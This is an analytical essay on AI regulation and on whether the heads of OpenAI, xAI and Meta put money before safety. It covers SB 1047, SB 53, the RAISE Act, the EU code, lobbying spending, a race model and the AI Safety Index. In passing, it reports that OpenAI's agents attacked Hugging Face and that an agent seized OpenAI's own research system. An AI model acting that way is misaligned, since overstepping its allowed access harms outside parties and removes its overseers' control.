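SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could enable mass killings, highly damaging cyberattacks, attacks on public infrastructure or the making of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut down models under their control and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, according to The Markup (2024). The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.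 OpenAI, xAI and Meta had promised some of these things in Seoul three months earlier, but nobody could enforce those promises.

Musk endorsed California's AI bill on August 26, 2024. He called the decision "a tough call" but wrote that the state should probably pass the bill because of AI's "risk to the public", Fortune (2024) reported. Hinton also supported the bill. Rob Keele, then xAI's head of legal, signed a statement of support with Hinton and employees of several AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

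Musk's support for the bill is some of the best evidence in his favor. xAI was building one of the world's largest computing centers in Memphis and would soon have trained models that the law covered. He also broke with investors such as Marc Andreessen, who opposed the bill. But writing a post took little effort, he is not known to have spent money on the campaign, and the law would have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing, at least as much as xAI.

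In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) praised the aim of safe development but argued that Congress should regulate frontier models. It gave these reasons:

- Federal agencies know more about weapons and national security, and states would compete with them for scarce experts.
- A patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken America's lead over China.
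- Engineers and companies might leave California.

A state agency has little access to secret knowledge about weapons, so the point about expertise is a good one. The point about leaving California is weak because, as Wiener replied, the bill applied to any developer doing business there, and moving to another state would not have exempted it.

OpenAI raised few objections to the duties in SB 1047 themselves, and the federal measures it praised were much weaker. The bills it endorsed in the letter supported a government testing institute, shared research computers and AI education, but would not have required developers to make their models safe. President Biden's executive order did require developers to report safety tests, but a later president could cancel it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Altman himself had asked the Senate in May 2023 for stricter regulation than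 SB 1047 proposed, with a federal agency that would license powerful models and could withdraw the license.

Meta's main objection was that the bill would discourage open-weight models, which their developers can't control after release. That loss of control is also a reason to demand more care before release. Wiener partly addressed Meta's objection by requiring a shutdown only for models still under the developer's control, and by moving responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying someone else's model. Meta still opposed the bill.

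People outside the AI companies also opposed SB 1047, including several Democratic members of Congress. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, saying that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic, which the law would also have covered, had concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

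Wiener tried again the next year with SB 53, which relies on openness rather than on liability, as SB 1047 had (Fortune, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Large developers must write and follow rules for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their frontier models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. OpenAI was worth $500 billion that autumn.

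Even so, OpenAI resisted it. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI some duplicate paperwork and weakened California's power to enforce its own rules.

That year Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, also wrote favorably about proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). The best-known version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

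OpenAI also sent a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53. Calvin said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Musk's side in his lawsuit. That could justify asking about money from Musk, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

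The version of New York's RAISE Act passed by the legislature in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53 and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and they face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The AI Alliance, a group started by Meta and IBM, campaigned against the bill. OpenAI supported the final version, though it still wanted a federal law.

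*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face did not fall under the disclosure and enforcement rules in California's SB 53, so OpenAI had no duty under that law to tell anyone about it. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

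OpenAI had already decided to monitor its own models in this way, at considerable expense. An amended law would have made its rivals pay for the same monitoring. That suits OpenAI's interests, but a company that wants to be careful and fears being undercut would also ask for it. The request therefore counts somewhat in Altman's favor, though it came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked someone. OpenAI also wanted to define an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose confidential information. That definition might not cover an agent seizing OpenAI's own research system, as happened in July.

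### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue, which would be about $6 billion for Meta. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they are obeying the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires signatories to assess the risk of weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, and to report serious incidents.

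OpenAI signed the whole code, as did Anthropic and Google. Signing is only modest evidence in OpenAI's favor, because the law would have bound it anyway and signing makes compliance easier to show. OpenAI had also worked to soften the Act while lawmakers were writing it. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, Time published documents showing that the company had lobbied against treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk.

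xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright rules went too far. The choice fits Musk's stated view that the state should regulate AI's dangers, and he was under no obligation to sign anything. xAI's later conduct makes the signature less impressive, since the framework that it wrote to follow the code contains no numerical limits. Musk also has little patience for rules he considers unrelated to danger. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

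Meta signed no part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But within two weeks xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the rest, so objections to the copyright rules can't explain why Meta refused the safety chapter too. Meta may have refused it because it covers loss of control, which Meta then considered too theoretical for its own framework. If so, Meta disagreed about the danger but wasn't necessarily indifferent to it.

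### Money for lobbying and elections

Much of the political money linked to these companies came from individuals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spent far more on AI politics than the company is known to have spent. He and his wife, Anna, gave to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

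| Whose money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $65 million, committed by February 2026 | Super PACs backing state candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Meta | About $26 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI | About $3 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI | $10 million, committed in January 2026 | A proposed California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots |
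| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million in 2025, and a second $25 million committed later | Leading the Future |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards with significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

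The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal election records, gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

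OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against Bores, a main author of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had supported six months earlier. A company and its president can disagree, and Altman is not responsible for what Brockman does with his own money. But candidates who saw Bores attacked could reasonably conclude that writing an AI safety law would bring a well-funded opponent, even if OpenAI supported the law.

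The two networks and other AI committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 cycle. Most of the Republicans they backed in close general-election contests lost. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, a judgment about results that leaves unclear whether he had objected to the spending on principle.

Meta's spending is stronger evidence about Zuckerberg, because the money is the company's own and he controls the company. Its political committees concentrated on state elections, and Meta complained that inconsistent state rules could hold back AI. The sum is small for Meta but large for state politics, where a legislative campaign may cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Meta also has many other reasons to want allies in state government, including proposed laws on social media and children, so not all of this money is evidence about its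 position on AI safety.

Musk is not among the known main donors to either network. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, but that campaign was not mainly about AI law.

### Federal rules in 2026

Two years after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". He held to that position until shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject such approvals and to fund testing by the Commerce Department.

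The same week, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft law that would override, or preempt, state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption can be sensible if the federal rules are strong, but it leaves the public with less protection than before if they are weak.

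OpenAI's position changed after the summer's incidents. On September 9 it asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported. The rules would include:

- common methods for testing models and for independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
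- monitoring of models for misaligned behavior
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment.

The last item is close to what Altman opposed in June, although a test is not a government license, and much depends on who decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. On September 15 it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest developers. OpenAI had never before backed such a federal requirement, according to CBS News.

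Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation "is usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's shifting preferences between states and Congress make sense if the company wants to write the rules. Both are right to be suspicious, because OpenAI can afford audits more easily than a smaller rival, and a federal law might protect it from hostile states. Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and California sued the company in November.

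But someone who sincerely wanted safer AI would ask for much the same things. The better test of OpenAI's sincerity is whether it keeps pressing for binding rules now that the scandal is fading. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Lehane promised before the midterms to campaign for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems, but he did not specify what those limits would be.

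In August the White House was considering a national AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the body the American securities industry uses to police its own brokers. Zuckerberg objected in a phone call with Trump, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relied on Business Insider's account from a White House official. He argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's preference for light regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan. Reports differ on who placed the call.

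Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that both versions of the regulator then under discussion would have left industry in charge. If the official's account is accurate, Zuckerberg wanted to weaken even an industry-run regulator. The regulator would have bound Meta's American rivals as well, so he can't have objected only because Meta would fall behind them.

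In September, Senators John Thune (Republican), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) were negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month Republican senators stopped an attempt to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By early December Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier models.

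Musk signed the voluntary White House accord in September, but xAI does not appear to have taken a clear position on the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft. His support for SB 1047, now more than two years old, therefore remains his strongest action on AI law.

### The companies' objections

The complaint about conflicting state rules is partly fair. States considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and complying with fifty different definitions of a dangerous model would waste effort that could go into safety. But the two main state laws on frontier models ended up very similar. The complaint also supports replacing state laws with a federal one, which doesn't justify a moratorium without a federal law in their place or Altman's opposition to federal approvals.

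The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called SB 1047 premature and said it would stifle American advances. Although business groups often say that AI laws hurt small developers, SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted them, and most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if such laws led Meta to stop releasing the open models they build on. This risk supports Meta's opposition to SB 1047, which would have created liability, much better than it supports OpenAI's resistance to SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish what they are doing.

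The argument about competition with China is harder to answer, because an American law can't bind Chinese laboratories. A law that held back American models for a year could let Chinese developers, who might be less careful, catch up. Zuckerberg reportedly warned Trump that even a month's delay could endanger the American lead (Tech Times UK, *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation*, 2026).

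But the laws that passed mainly required companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, which takes far less than a month. Zuckerberg had also spent years giving Meta's best models to anyone who wanted them, including people in China. At the time of the call, Meta was itself holding back Muse. Meta could keep training better models during that delay, and a law could similarly require tests before release while letting research continue.

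## Whether profit explains the record

OpenAI, xAI and Meta have each weakened or missed safety promises, though OpenAI and Meta have also held back products at some cost. Hinton blames the lapses on the men in charge putting money before safety. Other motives could have led to much of the same conduct.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Greed | The leader gives up safety when enough money is at stake, and takes a large share of the profits himself |
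| A race nobody can leave alone | He drops expensive precautions when rivals catch up, keeps the cheap ones, and welcomes rules that bind everyone |
| A belief that others would do worse | He insists on staying in front even if it loses him money, and dislikes any slowdown that might let a worse rival pass |
| Honest disagreement about the danger | He says the same thing for years, and guards well against the dangers he does believe in |
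| A wish for power | He gives up money to keep control, and resists boards and inspectors even when obeying them would be cheap |

These motives can mix, and money matters in most of them. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, so a leader who wants to win, or thinks he has to, needs investors, who want profits. The most useful cases are those where a leader had to choose between money and something else he might want.

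### Fears that came before the companies

Some critics are more cynical than Hinton and think AI leaders don't believe their own warnings. They say the companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to shut out smaller competitors. If these critics are right, Hinton is wrong that the leaders understand the risks.

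Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei worked outside the technology industry. Musk's warnings of 2014 and Altman's blog post of February 2015 also predate both companies.

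This is strong evidence against the marketing theory, and it supports Hinton's claim that Altman and Musk understand the risks. But it doesn't show whether they care, because someone can believe for ten years that a technology is deadly and still build it, for good or bad reasons.

Alexander also lists researchers who left AI companies to warn about the dangers. Kokotajlo risked shares worth about $2 million when he left OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. They understood the risk and turned down the money, which Hinton says Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg won't do. But a chief executive who resigns also gives up his power to make the company safer, and his successor may care less about safety than he did.

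The argument from early warnings does not apply to Zuckerberg, who was dismissing such fears in 2017. His doubts about extinction may be sincere, and LeCun, who has left Meta and now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he still isn't worried. But a leader who honestly disagreed with Hinton about extinction should still have guarded against the dangers he did accept. Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children, and the reported decision to launch Muse despite known faults, suggest that Zuckerberg did not reliably do so.

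### Why two careful companies might still race

Competition can make two companies race even if both leaders care about safety and would prefer that everyone slow down. An invented example with simple numbers shows how.

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each can either race or slow down to do more safety work. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both slow down, 6% if only one races and 10% if both race. Leading the field is worth 10 points, which the companies split evenly if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets all 10. The people running both companies care about safety, so each subtracts one point for every percentage point of risk.

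| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −6, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets −6 | A gets −5, B gets −5 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets −5 by racing and −6 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get −5, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

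Two leaders indifferent to the risk would also race. They subtract nothing for it, so each gains 5 points by racing, whatever the other company does. Since leaders may race whether or not they care about the risk, the fact that OpenAI, xAI and Meta are racing is poor evidence for Hinton's charge.

The race only partly excuses the leaders. In the example, racing always gains a company 5 points and adds 4 percentage points of risk. A leader who subtracted more than 1.25 points for each percentage point of risk would slow down even if the other company didn't. The leaders in the table care about risk, but they care more about the lead than about those 4 percentage points.

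Whether that fits Hinton's charge depends on why they want the lead. If they want it for the money, the weak reading of the charge is true of them, regardless of the race. If they want it because they expect the other company to handle the technology badly, safety is part of their reason for racing. Altman and Musk have both given this reason, but it is hard to test because each decides for himself who counts as a worse rival.

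### Acts that would tell careful leaders from indifferent ones

An enforceable agreement to slow down would take each careful leader in the example from −5 points to 3, so each should be willing to give up to 8 points to get it, for instance by letting inspectors in, revealing some secrets or accepting fines. The indifferent leaders would get 5 points with or without an agreement, so they should be unwilling to give up anything for one.

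By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But they would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same terms, and outsiders could verify it. Nobody offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

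A careful leader caught in the race would make such an offer, but so might an indifferent one who expected that nobody would ever meet the conditions. A leader's efforts to bring those conditions about are therefore better evidence of motive than the offer. Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 counts in his favor. OpenAI's request for binding rules in 2026 counts in Altman's, though less so because it came after the Hugging Face attack. Zuckerberg's reported attempt to soften a federal regulator counts against him, unless he really thinks the danger is small.

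Precautions that barely weaken a company's position are another good test. Suppose a measure would reduce the risk by one percentage point and the company's position by only 0.2 points. A careful leader would adopt it even if no rival did, because he comes out 0.8 points ahead, whereas an indifferent leader wouldn't bother.

Competition therefore can't explain why xAI released Grok 4 without a system card or why Meta's staff approved romantic chatbot conversations with children. Greed doesn't explain these lapses well either, since so little money was at stake. They are better evidence for Hinton's claim that "they don't give a s***" than for his claim that "they'd rather have the money". He treated the two claims as one, although someone can be careless without being greedy.

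### What each man stands to gain

Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, which is very unusual for the head of such a valuable company. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the latest reported valuation, at which even 1% of OpenAI would be worth $12.5 billion. Forbes estimates Altman's whole fortune at about $4 billion.

In a September 2026 interview with Vanity Fair, Altman said his only exposure to OpenAI was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old Y Combinator investment. He now thinks refusing shares was a mistake. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying that most people don't think that way, so having no equity had destroyed trust in him. He also said that money used to motivate him a great deal, but there was nothing more he wanted to buy. Nobody has reported that OpenAI has given him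 shares since.

Altman does profit from OpenAI indirectly. At the end of 2025, he held more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest holding was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company with no revenue that agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy in the future. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal, but that he took no part in either company's decision.

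Altman has steered business towards his own investments, so he isn't indifferent to money, even if he followed the rules on conflicts of interest. But he passed up OpenAI shares that would be worth far more than those investments, which suggests that money isn't his main aim. Brockman took shares, as founders usually do. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake is worth almost $30 billion.

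Altman has also delayed OpenAI's public offering until at least 2027. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", this would be an ill-advised moment. If safety were the real reason, the delay would be a costly safety step. But the New York Times had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, after SpaceX's shares had jumped and then fallen. OpenAI also reportedly raised another $11 billion in November, so waiting doesn't seem to have left it short of capital.

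Musk has far more money at stake, though most of it does not come from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that before SpaceX went public, he held about 5 billion of its shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the expected price. The public offering took his fortune past $1 trillion on paper, according to *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026). *Elon Musk's trillion dollars aren't real* (McCormick, 2026) adds that he draws no salary and could not sell his shares without collapsing their value. SpaceX's board has promised him another billion shares, but only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live permanently on Mars.

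Musk's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Investors may still pay more for SpaceX because it owns the AI business, whose computers bring in money even when Grok falls behind rival models. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A year of those payments would equal about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

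Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025 and held about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. His fortune rises and falls with Meta's share price, which depends increasingly on investors' confidence in its AI plans. In October 2026 Fortune reported that he had told Meta's directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions, and that Meta had responded by creating a new class of stock. This has nothing to do with AI safety, but it suggests that money can still influence the decisions of someone who is already immensely rich.

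Zuckerberg's and Musk's control of their companies also weakens the excuse that investors push them to move fast. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to go public. Investors can sell their shares if either man puts safety first, but they can't dismiss him. The excuse is more plausible for Altman, who has no votes from shares and answers to a board.

### Power and winning

When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true". He added that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact, and that he hoped to make a lasting difference, Dina reports. His answer is somewhat credible because few executives would admit that power is even close to the truth, though people don't always know their own motives, and a wish for impact sounds better than a wish for money. The answer also fits the 2017 email in which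 Brockman and Sutskever asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers used old messages to portray Musk as power-hungry, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children" in a conversation about OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman is Musk's opponent and was recalling an old remark, but the evidence of Musk's bids for control of OpenAI and his hold on SpaceX doesn't depend on Altman's memory.

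Money can also be a way to win. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a dangerous arms race. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account in which Hedley says Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Few companies were near the frontier then and OpenAI had no investors to satisfy, so an agreement would have been much easier to reach than it is now. Hedley's story is about Brockman and doesn't cover what Altman or Musk thought of the plan.

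Whether these men want money or power affects what might make them act more safely. Fines or a cap on profits might restrain someone who wants money, but someone who wants to be the one to build superintelligence would pay the fines and carry on. An outside body with the authority to stop a training run or block a release would restrain both. Hinton's call for regulation therefore makes sense even if he is wrong about the motive.

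### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Hinton did not name Amodei or Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and both run companies that compete with OpenAI, xAI and Meta. If their companies behave like those three, the shared conduct is poor evidence about the characters of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg.

In his November interview with Channel 4 News, Hinton gave Anthropic credit for its warnings, but he wasn't convinced that it should keep going in case China got there first. He described a choice between working for a company that "worries more about safety than the other companies", in the hope that it wins, and trying to slow everything down. According to Kennedy, Hinton firmly favours slowing down.

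Hinton therefore faults Anthropic's reasoning, not its leaders' concern for safety. But Altman has been making much the same argument since 2015, with Google in place of China, so Hinton must have some other reason to think Amodei is sincere and Altman isn't. His remarks to City AM suggest the reason is his low opinion of Altman's honesty.

Anthropic has gone back on its word too. In February 2026, it replaced a promise in its safety framework to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds before it had adequate safeguards. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that, according to Sabina Nong, who led the research for the Future of Life Institute's Index, Anthropic will now consider such a pause only if its competitors do the same. Nong adds that OpenAI attached similar conditions to its own commitments, while Google DeepMind and Meta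 dropped theirs entirely.

Four companies with very different leaders retreated from the same kind of promise. It's unlikely that each leader separately became greedier, so competition probably explains more of the retreat than character does. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and is one of the industry's harshest critics, told Krishan that people in the laboratories "feel really trapped in this race". But all four companies also stood to lose a lot of money by pausing, so profit may still have been part of the reason.

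In the same month that it dropped the promise, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Amodei was therefore willing to lose money over a principle, but not to let competitors get ahead while Anthropic paused. A belief that others would behave worse explains this much better than greed does.

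Other critics judge Anthropic more severely than Hinton does. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Some signatories want AI development to go faster, so it is very unlikely that all of them objected to Anthropic's speed.

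News searches found no direct reply from Anthropic. When Axios asked it that month about its employees' fears, the company said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. It went ahead with a public offering that valued it at more than $2 trillion, as Kennedy notes. Altman had called the autumn a bad time for OpenAI to go public. If going public during a safety crisis is a sign of preferring money, it counts against Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

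Google DeepMind is harder to judge because it is one part of a very large company, and Hassabis answers to Google's management. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear who there could stop a release that executives wanted. It also found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' conduct justified. Hinton worked at Google for ten years, so he may have left Hassabis out because he knows him better or is less willing to criticize former colleagues.

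### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index is the most convenient way to compare all five companies on the same scale. The latest edition came out in July 2026 and gave these grades:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Score out of 4.3 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
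| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

The institute's staff used public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how it treats whistleblowers. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the Index began. Seven experts then graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against one another. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

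The method has several weaknesses. The panel relied mostly on what companies chose to publish and couldn't check whether it was true, so a company can gain marks by writing good documents. The institute admits that the Index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the panel's seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed in the fight over SB 53. But because the institute averages the grades, a single hostile reviewer could lower OpenAI's score only a little.

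A bigger problem is that the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses, the launch of Muse and the arrival of evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI might now score lower for its failures or higher for its response to them.

The grades still bear on the charge. OpenAI scored lower than Anthropic but higher than Google DeepMind, so the Index gives no reason to name Altman and leave out Hassabis. Meta and xAI did clearly worse than all three, although the five companies face much the same competition. Competition may explain why even Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, but it does not explain xAI's F for governance and accountability, because a company can protect its whistleblowers without slowing its research.
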